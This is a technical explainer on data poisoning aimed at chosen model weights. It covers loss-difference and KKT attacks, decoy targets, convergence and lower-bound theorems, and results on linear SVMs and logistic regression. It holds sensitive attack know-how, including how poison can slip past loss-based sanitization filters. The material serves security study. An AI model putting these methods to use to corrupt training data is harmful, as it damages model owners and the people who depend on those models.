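# Data poisoning aimed at a chosen set of network weights, and why a low loss at the target is not enough

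## What does it mean to steer training toward a chosen network?

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of a machine-learning system's training data, by inserting or modifying examples. It distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model's parameters directly. The first known poisoning attack, from 2006, corrupted a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

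Steering training toward a chosen network means picking one complete set of weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and choosing training data so that ordinary training produces those weights. This goal is narrower than that of most poisoners, who want a bad result such as a spam filter that misses spam or one misclassified image.

### How training arrives at its weights

A training example is a pair (x, y), such as an image x and its label y. The loss on an example measures how badly the network answers it. The training loss L(w) is the average loss over the training set for a network with weights w. Its gradient, ∇L(w), lists how fast the training loss rises as each weight increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the training loss.

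Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes many such steps, each computed from a small batch of examples. The program picks random starting weights, shuffles the data, cuts it into batches, and for batch number t applies the update

w(t) = w(t−1) − α × (average gradient over batch t, evaluated at w(t−1)),

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the result of a whole run as M(D). With the starting weights, the order of the data and settings such as α held fixed, the final weights are a function of the dataset D alone. A poisoner works by changing D. The start and the order sit inside M, and a program normally generates both from a single number, the random seed.

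Fixing the random seed does not always determine the weights in practice. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, repeated training runs with the same start and the same batches. The weights were identical after 10,000 steps on CPUs but diverged within 100 steps on GPUs, whose arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all such noise and found that slightly changing a single weight early in training led two otherwise identical runs to different minima. This sensitivity fades quickly as training continues.

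How much the starting weights matter depends on the shape of the loss. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Wherever the gradient of a convex loss is zero, the loss is as low as it can get. Adding the usual squared penalty on large weights (a regulariser) gives the loss exactly one lowest point, which gradient descent with a sensible learning rate approaches from any start. Linear support vector machines (SVMs) and logistic regression, two standard simple classifiers, have convex losses. Deep networks have non-convex losses with many separate valleys, along with humps and saddles where the gradient is also zero. The starting weights and the batch order help determine which valley a run ends in.

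### The game between attacker and victim

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, set the attack out as a game with four moves:

1. A clean training set is drawn at random from the true distribution of the data.
2. The attacker, who sees the clean set and knows the training process, fixes the target weights.
3. The attacker produces a set of poisoned points.
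4. The victim trains on the clean and poisoned points together.

The attacker wants the victim's model to land close to the target, but can do nothing after the third move. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) treats poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the attacker) commits first and a follower (the victim) responds, here by minimising the training loss. In experiments, the victim usually retrains from scratch on the mixed data rather than continuing from a model already trained on the clean data.

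Threat models differ in what the attacker can change. Suya and colleagues allow the attacker only to add points, arguing that changing or removing existing ones typically requires administrative access to the victim's system. The added points can have any features and any label, as long as they are valid inputs. Other threat models are more restrictive. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls the features but someone else supplies the label, as when antivirus software labels files that outsiders submit. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) lets the attacker flip labels but not change features or add points.

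Sosnin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limits on the features: bounded perturbations, where each altered example must stay within a set distance of the original, and arbitrary substitutions, where the new example may lie anywhere in a permitted domain. The choice of domain affects how much a poisoned example can change the weights. A point whose features can be any real number can contribute a far larger gradient than an image whose pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

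Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture and training settings; black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing; and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge is in between. An attacker can know everything on NIST's white-box list and still not know the random seed. Sosnin and colleagues assume the attacker also knows the starting weights and the data order. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), by contrast, the poisoning attacker adds labelled points to a set that the learner then shuffles, and the victim's model starts from its own independent weights.

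Suya and colleagues concede that their full-knowledge attacker may be unrealistic. The attacker in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) is much weaker, with no access to the training code, data or weights and no control over which web pages the model's developer collects. Assuming full knowledge is still useful for studying limits, because if an attacker who knows everything cannot reach some target weights, an attacker with the same powers over the data but less knowledge cannot reliably reach them either. However, success with full knowledge is poor evidence about the danger from attackers who know less.

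The attacker's budget is the poisoning ratio ε, the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points. Some results instead use the poisoned share of the final mixture, λ = ε/(1+ε). Adding 300 poisoned points to 10,000 clean ones gives ε = 0.03 and λ = 300/10,300, or about 0.029. The two are nearly equal at small budgets but differ more as the budget grows. ε exceeds 1 when poisoned points outnumber clean ones, while λ is always below 1.

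### Which model, and which data

Suya and colleagues divide poisoning attacks into objective-driven and model-targeted ones. An objective-driven attack optimises an effect and leaves the weights open. The 2022 attack by Lu and colleagues is an example, and it takes the form of two nested problems:

choose the poisoned points to maximise the loss of ŵ on held-out data,
where ŵ minimises the training loss on clean and poisoned points together.

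The attacker can aim for any ŵ that does badly on the held-out data. The same setup covers other objectives, such as giving one chosen test input the wrong label or planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. The problem is hard because the victim's training is nested inside the attacker's optimization. To improve a poisoned point, the attacker has to know how changing it would change the trained weights, which depends on the victim's training. Suya and colleagues report that attacks that follow gradients through this problem often get stuck at poisoned sets that no small change improves but that are still far from the best.

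A model-targeted attack has two steps. The attacker first finds weights that have the desired effect, for instance by training a model on a lot of mislabelled data or by directly overwriting the weights of a clean model (parameter corruption). The attacker then looks for data that would lead training to those weights.

Aiming at chosen weights lets an attacker use the same method for choosing data whether the goal is general damage or errors on one group of people, because the goal is already built into the target. It also simplifies the calculations, since the attacker can compute the loss and gradient of any candidate point at the target weights without knowing where training would end. Finally, a fixed target makes it possible to ask exactly what poisoning can achieve. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) observed that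 overwriting weights did far more damage than an existing poisoning attack that moved the weights by a comparable amount. They wanted to know whether the poisoning algorithms were weak or whether some weights cannot be reached with any data within the budget, which can only be settled once the weights in question are specified.

With this split, an attacker may choose weights that no permitted data will produce, when other weights would have done as much harm with less poisoning. In a 2022 paper, Lu and colleagues raised a version of this objection against an earlier attack that relied on target weights. They argued that such targets are hard to obtain for non-convex models and that nothing guarantees the target solves the attacker's original nested problem. Suya and colleagues leave the choice of the best target to future work and borrow a heuristic for picking one.

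### Same weights, same predictions, same harm

An attack can miss its target weights and still achieve what the attacker wanted, so the definition of success matters. The strictest standard is that the victim's network has the same weights as the target. A looser one is that it makes the same predictions on every input. The loosest is that it does the same harm, for example by losing as much test accuracy as the target does. A network that meets one standard also meets any looser one, but not necessarily a stricter one.

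Networks with different weights can be the same function. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the standard demonstration for a two-layer network f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and σ acts on each hidden neuron separately. Let P be a permutation, a matrix that merely reorders the neurons, and replace W₁ by PW₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ. Then

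W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x),

because reordering before σ is the same as reordering after it, and Pᵀ undoes P. A layer with d neurons has d! such orderings, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes; for 100 neurons that is about 10¹⁵⁸. Neurons of the common ReLU type, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged, add a continuous freedom. Double everything that flows into such a neuron, halve the weights leading out, and the function stays as it was. No attacker would care which of these copies the victim ends up with, yet by straight-line distance between weights a perfect copy can look like a wide miss. Kwok and colleagues therefore also compare networks after matching up their neurons.

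Networks with very different weights can also make similar predictions for reasons other than the symmetries. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Model Agreement via Anchoring* that when networks are trained close to the lowest error possible for their size, the disagreement between their predictions can shrink toward zero as the permitted size grows, however far apart their weights remain.

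Two networks can have the same accuracy and still make different predictions. In experiments by Bhojanapalli and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, separately trained copies of one network all scored about 91.7% but disagreed with one another on about 8% of the test images, even without any poisoning. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) points out that comparing two accuracy figures hides such differences.

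The main papers on model-targeted attacks measure closeness to the target in different ways. Suya and colleagues prove their results for a loss-based distance, the largest amount by which the victim's loss exceeds the target's on any possible point, which is close to requiring the same predictions. For the hinge loss, which SVMs use, they also show that a small loss-based distance forces the weights to be close. This guarantee cannot hold for deep networks in general, because a copy of the target with its neurons reordered has a loss-based distance of zero but may have very different weights. In their 2023 experiments, Lu and colleagues report the drop in test accuracy after retraining, which measures harm, and a victim may lose as much accuracy as the target while being quite a different network.

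### Three claims about a target

Three statements about target weights w* also sound alike. One is that w* has a low loss on the poisoned training set, either in absolute terms or compared with some other model. Another is that w* has zero gradient, which makes it a stationary point: the pulls of all the training examples balance, and a step computed from the full dataset would leave the weights where they are. Lu and colleagues built their 2023 theory on this condition,

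(1−λ) × (average clean gradient at w*) + λ × (average poisoned gradient at w*) = 0,

because for a non-convex loss they could not simply require that w* be the overall minimum. The remaining claim is that w* is the endpoint of an SGD run, from the start and with the batches that the victim actually uses.

A made-up loss with a single weight shows that having a low loss, having zero gradient and being reached by training are different properties. The loss L(w) = (w² − 1)² has two valleys, at w = −1 and w = 1, with a hump between them at w = 0. The weight −0.9 has a low loss, about 0.04, but the gradient there is about 0.68, so training would move away from it. The weight 0 has zero gradient but a loss of 1. The weight −1 has zero gradient and zero loss, the lowest possible, but gradient descent that starts at 0.5 and takes small steps converges to 1 instead.

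An endpoint does not strictly need zero gradient either, since a victim may stop early, and noise from small batches can keep the weights moving around a minimum. More important for the attacker, a claim about an endpoint is incomplete without a statement of which runs it covers. The guarantees of Sosnin and colleagues hold for one seed. An attacker who does not know the seed can at best ask how often the victim's training would finish at the target over random starts and shuffles.

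## Why should a low loss at the target help?

If the loss is strongly convex, an attacker can ignore the path that training takes. A strongly convex loss curves upward by at least a fixed amount m in every direction, as does any convex loss with the usual squared penalty on large weights. It has a single minimiser, ŵ, which full training reaches from any starting point, so the attacker succeeds if the poisoned data make the target w* that minimiser.

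How low the loss is at w* matters only in comparison with the loss at ŵ. For a strongly convex training loss L,

L(w*) − L(ŵ) ≥ (m/2) × ‖w* − ŵ‖²,

where ‖w* − ŵ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. If the target's loss is within δ of the lowest achievable loss, the victim's weights lie within √(2δ/m) of the target. This is the best argument for the low-loss proxy, the practice of scoring poisoned data by how low it makes the training loss at the target, either as an absolute number or relative to another model. The inequality supports the proxy when the other model is ŵ itself. But ŵ depends on the poisoned data, so the loss that the target has to match changes with every point the attacker adds.

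### Moving an average

Suppose a victim estimates a single number w from 100 clean points whose mean is 0, with a loss of (w − z)² on each point z. The mean minimises the total squared loss, so training on the clean data gives w = 0. The attacker wants the victim to end at w = 1 and may add ten points, a poisoning ratio of ε = 0.1.

If the attacker places all ten points at 1, each has zero loss at the target, but the 110 values sum to only 10, so the victim's estimate moves to just 10/110, or about 0.09. If the attacker places them at 11, the values sum to 110 and the estimate is exactly 1, although each of the ten points has a loss of (1 − 11)² = 100 at the target. The average training loss at the target is about 9 higher in the successful attack than in the failed one, so an attacker who compared the two sets by their absolute loss at the target would choose the wrong one.

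The useful quantity is the loss difference: the loss of the current model on a point minus the loss of the target on the same point. At the start, with the current model at 0, the loss difference of a point z is

(0 − z)² − (1 − z)² = 2z − 1,

which is 1 for a point at 1 and 21 for a point at 11. On the clean data the target does worse than the current model by 100 in total. Ten points at 1 make up only 10 of that deficit, whereas ten points at 11 contribute 210 and give the target the lower loss.

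Training can miss the target even when the target has a lower training loss than the original model. Suppose the clean model is at 0 and the target is at 1. Ten points at 6 each have a loss 11 lower at the target than at the clean model, and the total difference of 110 is enough to give the target the lower training loss. The victim still ends at 60/110, about 0.55, because weights between the two have a lower loss than both. An attacker who compares the target with only one fixed model can therefore stop too early.

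Poisoned points that fit the target perfectly are weak poison because their gradient there is zero. At w = 1, the clean points have a total gradient of 200, which pushes the estimate back toward 0. A poisoned point at 1 has a gradient of 2(1 − 1) = 0, while a point at 11 has a gradient of −20, so ten points at 11 cancel the clean gradient exactly. A perfect fit gives a zero gradient under any smooth loss that cannot go below zero, because a loss of zero is then a minimum. Poisoned points with zero loss at the target therefore cannot hold the weights there if the clean data pull them away.

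### Teaching a learner the wrong model

Choosing data for a known learner also has a benign form, called machine teaching. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defines it as the search for the best training set given a learning algorithm and a target model. In conference slides, Zhu gives a strict version in which the teacher must produce the exact parameters with the fewest examples. Like the objective-driven attacker's task, this is a nested problem. It is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a method that solves every case efficiently.

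Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, put an attacker in the teacher's place. In their experiments on classifiers the attacker edits the features of existing points, instead of adding new ones, and minimises

½‖ŵ − w*‖² + (c/2)‖X − X₀‖².

The first term is the distance between the victim's weights and the target. The second penalizes changing the original features X₀ into X, with c setting the strength of the penalty. For a convex learner, the attacker can replace the inner training problem with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that hold at the minimum. Without constraints on the weights, they reduce to the gradient being zero. Differentiating these equations shows how ŵ shifts when a data point shifts, and the attacker can then adjust the data by gradient descent.

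One baseline in their test on wine ratings came close to relying on low loss alone. The data had 1,600 wines with 11 measured features each, and the target was an SVM that relied mostly on alcohol content to predict quality. The "naive" baseline moved every wine to the nearest position where the target had zero loss. It induced the target with an effort of 515 on their scale, compared with 370 for the optimised attack.

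Zero loss at the target was enough here, though not for the average, because the attacker rewrote the whole training set, leaving no clean points to pull the weights away from the target. The SVM's hinge loss also helps. For a label y of +1 or −1, it is max(0, 1 − y·(w·x)), which is flat on one side of a kink and sloped on the other. A point exactly on the kink has zero loss but still resists any change of weights that would push it onto the slope. A smooth loss has no kink, so a zero-loss point can't hold the weights in place this way.

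In another of Mei and Zhu's examples, the final model fits the poisoned point badly. The data were 101 yearly counts of frozen days on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, and ordinary least squares found a decline of about 0.1 days a year. The attacker wanted a flat line with as little total absolute change to the counts as possible. The best attack changed only the last year's count. By the least-squares formula, cancelling a slope of that size requires raising that count by roughly 170 days, which puts it far from the flat line that the victim then fits.

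### Decoys, and low loss as a disguise

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018; journal version Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2021) studies attacks on a victim who filters the data before training. The attacker adds at most 3% poisoned points, and the victim discards the 5% of each class that look most anomalous under one of five tests. One test removes points with a high loss under a model trained on all the data, so a low loss also hides the poison from that test.

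Koh and colleagues call their target weights decoy parameters. A good decoy has a high test error and a low loss on the clean training data. To make one, the attacker takes test points on which the clean model has a high loss, flips their labels, adds several copies to the clean set and trains a model on the result. A short argument shows why the decoy should still fit the clean data reasonably well. The decoy has the lowest total loss on clean and flipped points together, so it does at least as well there as the clean model. Since losses are never negative, and leaving the weight penalty aside,

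clean loss of the decoy ≤ clean loss of the clean model + the clean model's loss on the flipped points.

The last term tends to be small. If the clean model has a high loss on a point's true label, it usually has a low loss on the opposite label.

With a decoy in hand, the attacker can run the KKT attack, which looks for poisoned points that make the following sum as close to zero as possible:

(average clean gradient at the decoy) + ε × (average poisoned gradient at the decoy).

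The clean term, which includes the penalty on large weights, is constant because the decoy and the clean data are fixed. If the sum reaches zero and the loss is strictly convex, the decoy is the minimiser, so the victim will learn it.

Koh and colleagues also prove that an attacker needs only two distinct poisoned points, one from each class, when the model is a two-class SVM or logistic regression and each class has a convex region of permitted features. If some poisoned set can induce a given set of weights, copies of two such points can induce them too. This takes no more points in total if fractional copies are allowed. For the SVM, finding the two points is a convex problem once the attacker fixes the number of copies in each class. Both points must lie on the kink or the slope of the hinge loss under the decoy, because a point that the decoy fits well enough to fall on the flat part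 contributes no gradient.

An earlier version of their min-max attack, from 2017, replaced the test loss with the training loss and repeatedly added the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model. With a small budget, this can produce points that the victim never learns to fit. These points raise the training loss without changing the model much, and a filter based on loss removes them. Koh and colleagues later also required each point to have a loss below a fixed cap at the decoy. The attacker now searches for points that the current model gets badly wrong and the decoy gets roughly right, which are in effect points with a large difference between the two losses.

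The attacker has to choose how tight to make the cap. In the example of the average, the point with the highest loss at the start that keeps its loss at the target within a cap b is 1 + √b. A cap of zero yields points at 1, which barely move the estimate, and a cap of 100 yields points at 11. The cap keeps the poison learnable and inconspicuous, but the poison moves the model because its loss under the current model is high.

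Despite the filters, adding 3% poisoned points raised a linear SVM's test error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Without the decoy constraint, the loss filter limited the min-max attack on Enron to 10% error. The KKT attack reached 17% error in 27 seconds, while an attack that followed gradients through the nested problem took 286 minutes.

These figures measure harm, and the victim models often did not reach the decoy weights. Koh and colleagues report that aiming for an ambitious decoy and falling short sometimes did more damage than reaching a modest one exactly.

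### Adding the point with the largest loss difference

Suya and colleagues made the loss difference the whole criterion. Their attack needs a target and the clean data, and builds the poisoned set one point at a time:

1. Train a model on the clean data and the poisoned points chosen so far.
2. Search all permitted inputs and labels for the point with the largest loss difference between this model and the target.
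3. Add that point to the poisoned set.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, the model does enough harm, or the largest loss difference falls below a threshold.

The search in step 2 also measures progress, because the largest loss difference it finds is the loss-based distance from the current model to the target. Unlike in the KKT attack, the attacker does not have to choose the number of poisoned points in advance.

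In the example of the average, suppose the permitted values run from −11 to 11. The first search selects 11, where the loss difference is 21. Retraining moves the estimate to 0.11, and the largest loss difference drops to 18.6, again at 11. The next round moves the estimate to 0.22 and reduces the largest difference to 16.3. After the tenth point the estimate is 1, every loss difference is zero, and the attack stops. The attacker retrains before choosing each point, so the target is always compared with the model that currently has the lowest training loss, which avoids the mistake made with the ten points at 6.

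The search is easier with the hinge loss than with logistic regression. With the hinge loss, the loss difference consists of linear pieces, and a standard solver can find the best point on each. With logistic regression, the search has many local peaks, so Suya and colleagues used gradient steps from several random starts to find an approximate answer. Retraining for every point is also slow. On MNIST 1–7, a set of handwritten ones and sevens, adding two copies of each point at a time roughly halved the running time and reduced attack success by at most 0.7%.

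### Why the procedure converges

The proof uses a repeated game from online learning. In each round, a learner commits to a model, an opponent reveals a data point, and the learner incurs the model's loss on that point. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. In the follow-the-leader strategy, the learner always chooses the model with the lowest total loss on everything revealed so far. Retraining on the clean data plus the poison is exactly this strategy if we treat the whole clean set as the first round and the attacker as the opponent.

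The best model in hindsight has a total loss no higher than the target's, so the learner's total loss exceeds the target's by at most the regret. In the first round, the target's loss on the clean data exceeds the clean model's by some amount H. In each later round, the attacker chooses the point where the learner's loss exceeds the target's by the most. Ignoring the weight penalty for now, these differences add up to at most the regret plus H over T rounds. The smallest difference is no larger than the average, so at least one of the T models has a loss-based distance to the target of at most (regret + H)/T.

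Theorem 1 in Suya and colleagues' paper is this bound with one correction:

δ = (Regret(T) + H) / (γT),

where δ is the loss-based distance to the target. The constant γ, which is positive and depends on the target, accounts for the penalty on large weights, which can make the learner's disadvantage in a round smaller than the loss difference alone. The proof in the appendix also includes the difference in weight penalties in H, a term that the theorem as stated leaves out.

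The bound shrinks to zero only if regret grows more slowly than T. Suya and colleagues show that regret grows like log T when the loss is convex with bounded slope and the penalty is strongly convex, or when the loss is itself strongly convex. After t points, one more point can shift a strongly convex minimiser by at most an amount proportional to 1/t, and the sum of these shifts, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T, grows like log T. A bounded slope limits how far each new point can shift the minimiser. For the hinge loss, the features must be bounded too, because a point's gradient grows with the size of its features.

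The theorem also assumes that each retraining finds the exact minimiser and that each search finds the point with the largest loss difference, though a search that always comes within a constant factor of the largest difference gives a similar guarantee. As in Suya and colleagues' game, the attacker has full knowledge and can freely choose which points to add. The theorem does not cover deep networks, on which they also ran a few trials.

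The target must also be attainable, meaning that it is the minimiser for some training set, which need not contain the clean data. Even an attainable target can require a very large number of poisoned points. If the values in the averaging example cannot exceed 1, a target of 1 is attainable, since a set made up entirely of ones has that mean. But adding n poisoned points at 1 moves the estimate only to n/(100 + n). The estimate reaches 0.5 with 100 poisoned points and 0.99 with 9,900, and no finite number brings it to 1. Theorem 1 guarantees convergence as poisoned points accumulate, but getting close may take many times as many points as the clean set contains.

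### Results on three data sets

Suya and colleagues tested the attack on linear SVMs and logistic regression. They split Adult, a census data set for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 (15,682 training examples after balancing), into 20 clusters. From three of these clusters they took the low-income people, all of whom the clean models classified correctly. Each target misclassified everyone in one of these three groups. For MNIST 1–7 (13,007 training images) and Dogfish (1,800 training images of dogs and fish), the targets had a higher error rate over the whole test set.

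They ran their own attack until the loss-based distance fell below a preset threshold, then gave the KKT attack the same target and number of points. The accuracies below are averages over four runs, measured on the selected group for Adult and on the full test set for the other datasets.

| Victim and data | Target's accuracy | Points added | After KKT attack | After loss-difference attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
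| SVM, Adult cluster 0 | 0% | 1,866 | 15.4% | 0.5% |
| SVM, Adult cluster 1 | 0% | 2,097 | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Logistic regression, Adult cluster 0 | 0% | 2,005 | 24.3% | 0.4% |
| Logistic regression, Adult cluster 1 | 0% | 1,630 | 95.8% | 0.5% |
| SVM, MNIST 1–7 | 83.3% | 6,192 | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| Logistic regression, MNIST 1–7 | 84.5% | 3,907 | 97.1% | 87.1% |
| SVM, Dogfish | 67.2% | 169 | 71.8% | 71.7% |
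| Logistic regression, Dogfish | 67.3% | 181 | 99.5% | 72.5% |

The gap between the two attacks is widest for logistic regression on Adult cluster 1. With poison equal to about 10% of the clean data, the model's accuracy on that cluster was 0.5% under the loss-difference attack and 95.8% under the KKT attack. Suya and colleagues attribute the KKT attack's failures on logistic regression to its objective, which is not convex for that model and is very hard to optimise. On Dogfish, logistic regression trained with the KKT attack's poison was slightly more accurate than the clean model, which scored 98.5%.

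The two attacks are much closer in effectiveness on SVMs. The KKT attack did more damage on the hardest MNIST target, and on Adult cluster 0 it was ahead at 60% and 80% of the full budget. It was also erratic, leaving 1.1% accuracy on that cluster with 80% of the budget but 15.4% with all of it.

Distances give better evidence of whether an attack reaches the chosen weights. On Adult cluster 0 with an SVM, the victim's straight-line and loss-based distances from the target after the full budget were both less than 2% of those left by the KKT attack. Victims came less close to their targets on Dogfish, where the stopping threshold for SVMs was a loss-based distance of 2.0, compared with 0.01 on Adult. As a result, the Dogfish victims were four or five percentage points more accurate than their hardest targets.

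### Choosing a cheaper target

The term H in Theorem 1 suggests that a target needs less poison when it fits the clean data nearly as well as the clean model does, because the poison has a smaller deficit to overcome. In the averaging example, a target of 0.5 has a clean deficit of 25, and five points at 11 move the estimate past it. A target of 1 has a clean deficit of 100 and needs ten such points.

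Suya and colleagues used the decoy recipe for most of their experiments, then changed one step. They updated the model as they went, instead of always using the clean model to find the high-loss points. On MNIST 1–7 with an SVM, this produced targets with similar error rates and lower clean loss. For the target meant to have 15% error, the total clean loss fell from 5,428 to 4,642, and the number of poisoned points needed to come within a loss-based distance of 0.1 fell from 6,762 to 3,206.

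Part of that reduction may reflect an easier goal, since the target that needed fewer points was also slightly less harmful, with 84.5% accuracy against 83.3%. The pair meant to have 10% error is a fairer comparison because their accuracies were almost equal, at 88.9% and 88.8%. In that pair, the clean loss fell from 4,941 to 3,233 and the number of points from 5,810 to 2,432. The number of points does not fall in proportion to the clean loss, and the theorem does not imply that it should, since it gives only an upper limit on the distance after a given number of points. Suya and colleagues derive a separate lower bound on the number of points from the same comparison of losses.

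Label flipping can itself serve as an attack, but an inefficient one. Producing the original target for 5% error on MNIST 1–7 took 6,510 flipped points, while the loss-difference attack came close to that target's accuracy with 1,737. Choosing a target with more error than the budget could achieve also helped, as Koh and colleagues had found with their decoys. Suya and colleagues used a low-loss target with 15% error, stopped at a fixed budget of ε = 0.15, and cut an SVM's accuracy to 88.6%. At the same budget, the 2017 min-max attack, with its measures for evading defences removed, cut accuracy only to 93.9%.

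## How much poisoned data does a given target need?

Theorem 1 limits how far the victim can be from the target after a given number of poisoned points. A second theorem by Suya and colleagues gives a number of points below which no attack can produce the target. If no data within the budget can make the target a point where training would stay, then no choice of starting weights or batch order can make training end there.

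### Beating every rival model

The argument compares the target with one rival model at a time. If the rival has a lower total loss on the clean data, the poison has to make up the deficit. A single poisoned point can make up at most the largest loss difference between the rival and the target on any permitted point. The attacker therefore needs at least

(target's total clean loss − rival's total clean loss) / (largest loss difference on one point)

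poisoned points. With fewer, the rival still has a lower loss than the target on the mixed data, so a victim who minimises the loss will not end up with the target. Every rival gives a valid minimum, and Theorem 2 takes the largest of them. The full formula counts the penalty on large weights as part of each model's loss.

In the averaging example, the target is 1 and poisoned points can take values from −11 to 11. Against a rival at 0, the target has a deficit of 100 and each poisoned point can recover at most 21, so the attacker needs at least five. This minimum rises as the rival gets closer to the target, reaching eight at 0.5 and ten at 0.99, and ten is the number the attack uses. As the rival approaches 1, the deficit and the recoverable amount both shrink to zero, but their ratio approaches 10, which is the total clean gradient at the target, 200, divided by the strongest opposing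 gradient one poisoned point can supply, 20.

Real problems have too many rival models to try them all, so Suya and colleagues tried the intermediate models that their attack produced. They computed the bound only for SVMs, because for logistic regression their search might miss the largest loss difference, which would make the denominator too small and the supposed minimum too high. The bound applies to the model the attack induced, which was close but not identical to the original target.

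| SVM target | Lower bound | Points the attack used |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, cluster 0 | 1,667 | 1,866 |
| Adult, cluster 1 | 1,831 | 2,097 |
| Adult, cluster 2 | 1,863 | 2,163 |
| MNIST 1–7, 5% error | 874 | 1,737 |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | 3,850 | 5,458 |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 4,904 | 6,192 |
| Dogfish, 10% error | 15 | 32 |
| Dogfish, 20% error | 45 | 89 |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 83 | 169 |

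On Adult cluster 0, the attack used at most 12% more points than the minimum needed to induce the same model. On Dogfish, it used about twice the lower bound on that minimum, so either the attack uses more points than necessary there or the bound is too low. Suya and colleagues lean toward the first explanation because the bound peaked partway through each run and later models did not raise it. This is weak evidence, since the theorem takes the maximum over all rival models and each run checks only a small selection of them.

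The bound applies to one exact model, so another model that also misclassifies everyone in cluster 0 might need fewer than 1,667 poisoned points. A corollary covers every victim model within a chosen loss-based distance of the target, but it subtracts an allowance for each clean point. It therefore gives a useful minimum only if the target's average clean loss exceeds the rival's by more than that allowance.

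Theorem 2 also assumes that the victim finds the weights with the lowest loss. Training a deep network may not find them, so a target may still be reachable even if other weights have a lower loss.

### Balancing the gradients

Lu and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition. They call target weights poisoning reachable if some permitted poison makes them a stationary point of the loss on the mixed data. This requires the poison's average gradient at the target to equal −g/ε, where g is the average clean gradient there and ε is the poisoning ratio. G is the set of average gradients that permitted poison can produce at the target. Mixing two poison sets mixes their average gradients, so G is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its members. The target is reachable at ratio ε exactly when −g/ε lies in G.

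When the budget ε is small, −g/ε lies far from the origin, because a few poisoned points have to balance a large clean set. As the budget grows, −g/ε moves in a straight line toward the origin, and the smallest sufficient budget is the one at which it first enters G. Any larger budget also suffices, because the attacker can add copies of the whole balanced mixture, including its clean points, without disturbing the balance.

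For some targets, the line enters G only at the origin, or not at all. Suppose the values in the averaging example cannot exceed 1 and the target is 1. Every permitted point z has a gradient of 2(1 − z) at the target, which is never negative. The clean gradient is positive, so no poison can cancel it. This is why adding more points at 1 moved the estimate closer to 1 but never all the way there.

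Least squares with unrestricted data is the opposite extreme, where any positive ratio of poisoned to clean data is enough for any target, even if the victim also penalises large weights. The loss ½(y − w·x)² has the gradient (w·x − y)x, so the attacker can point x along the clean gradient and then choose y to give the product the size and sign needed for the gradients to balance. In the averaging example, one point at 101 moves the estimate exactly to 1.

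Statisticians already knew that a single bad point can drag a least-squares fit arbitrarily far. Lu and colleagues show that the attacker can also choose where the fit lands. An attacker who uses only a few points has to place them far from the clean data. Limiting the permitted values raises the minimum number of points. For example, the attacker needs ten if no value can exceed 11.

### The threshold for logistic regression

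Logistic regression has a minimum even when the attacker can use features of any size. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and write u = yx for a point's features multiplied by its label. The loss is log(1 + exp(−w·u)), and its gradient is

−u / (1 + exp(w·u)).

The balance condition has one equation per weight. Taking the inner product of both sides with the target w reduces these to a single equation. Each poisoned point contributes −s/(1 + exp(s)) to it, where s = w·u is the point's margin under the target. The margin is positive if the target classifies the point correctly, and larger if it does so more confidently.

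Suppose w·g is positive, which means that the clean loss would fall if all the target's weights shrank slightly. The poison has to contribute a negative amount to compensate, so it needs points that the target classifies correctly. Moving such a point farther out increases s, but it also makes the target more confident about the point, and the gradient of the logistic loss fades exponentially with confidence. The best compromise is s ≈ 1.28, where the contribution is about −0.2785. No point of any size can do better. The balance condition then requires

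0 ≥ w·g − 0.2785ε,

which rearranges to ε ≥ τ, with the reachability threshold

τ = max(w·g / 0.2785, 0).

The constant 0.2785 is W(1/e), where W is Lambert's function, the inverse of x·exp(x).

For logistic regression with unrestricted features, a budget of τ is also sufficient if w·g is positive. The attacker can place all the poison at a single point on the line through the origin along g, at the distance where s is 1.28. The poisoned gradient then points directly against the clean one, so matching one inner product is enough to satisfy the whole vector equation. If w·g is zero or negative, any positive ratio is enough. Because the loss is convex, a reachable target is also a minimum of the training loss. In a small two-dimensional test by Lu and colleagues, their Gradient Canceling attack cut accuracy from 100% to 0% once ε reached τ.

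The same derivation works, with a different constant, for other linear classifiers whose loss depends only on the margin. The constant is 1 for the hinge loss of an SVM and 1/e (about 0.37) for the exponential loss used in AdaBoost.

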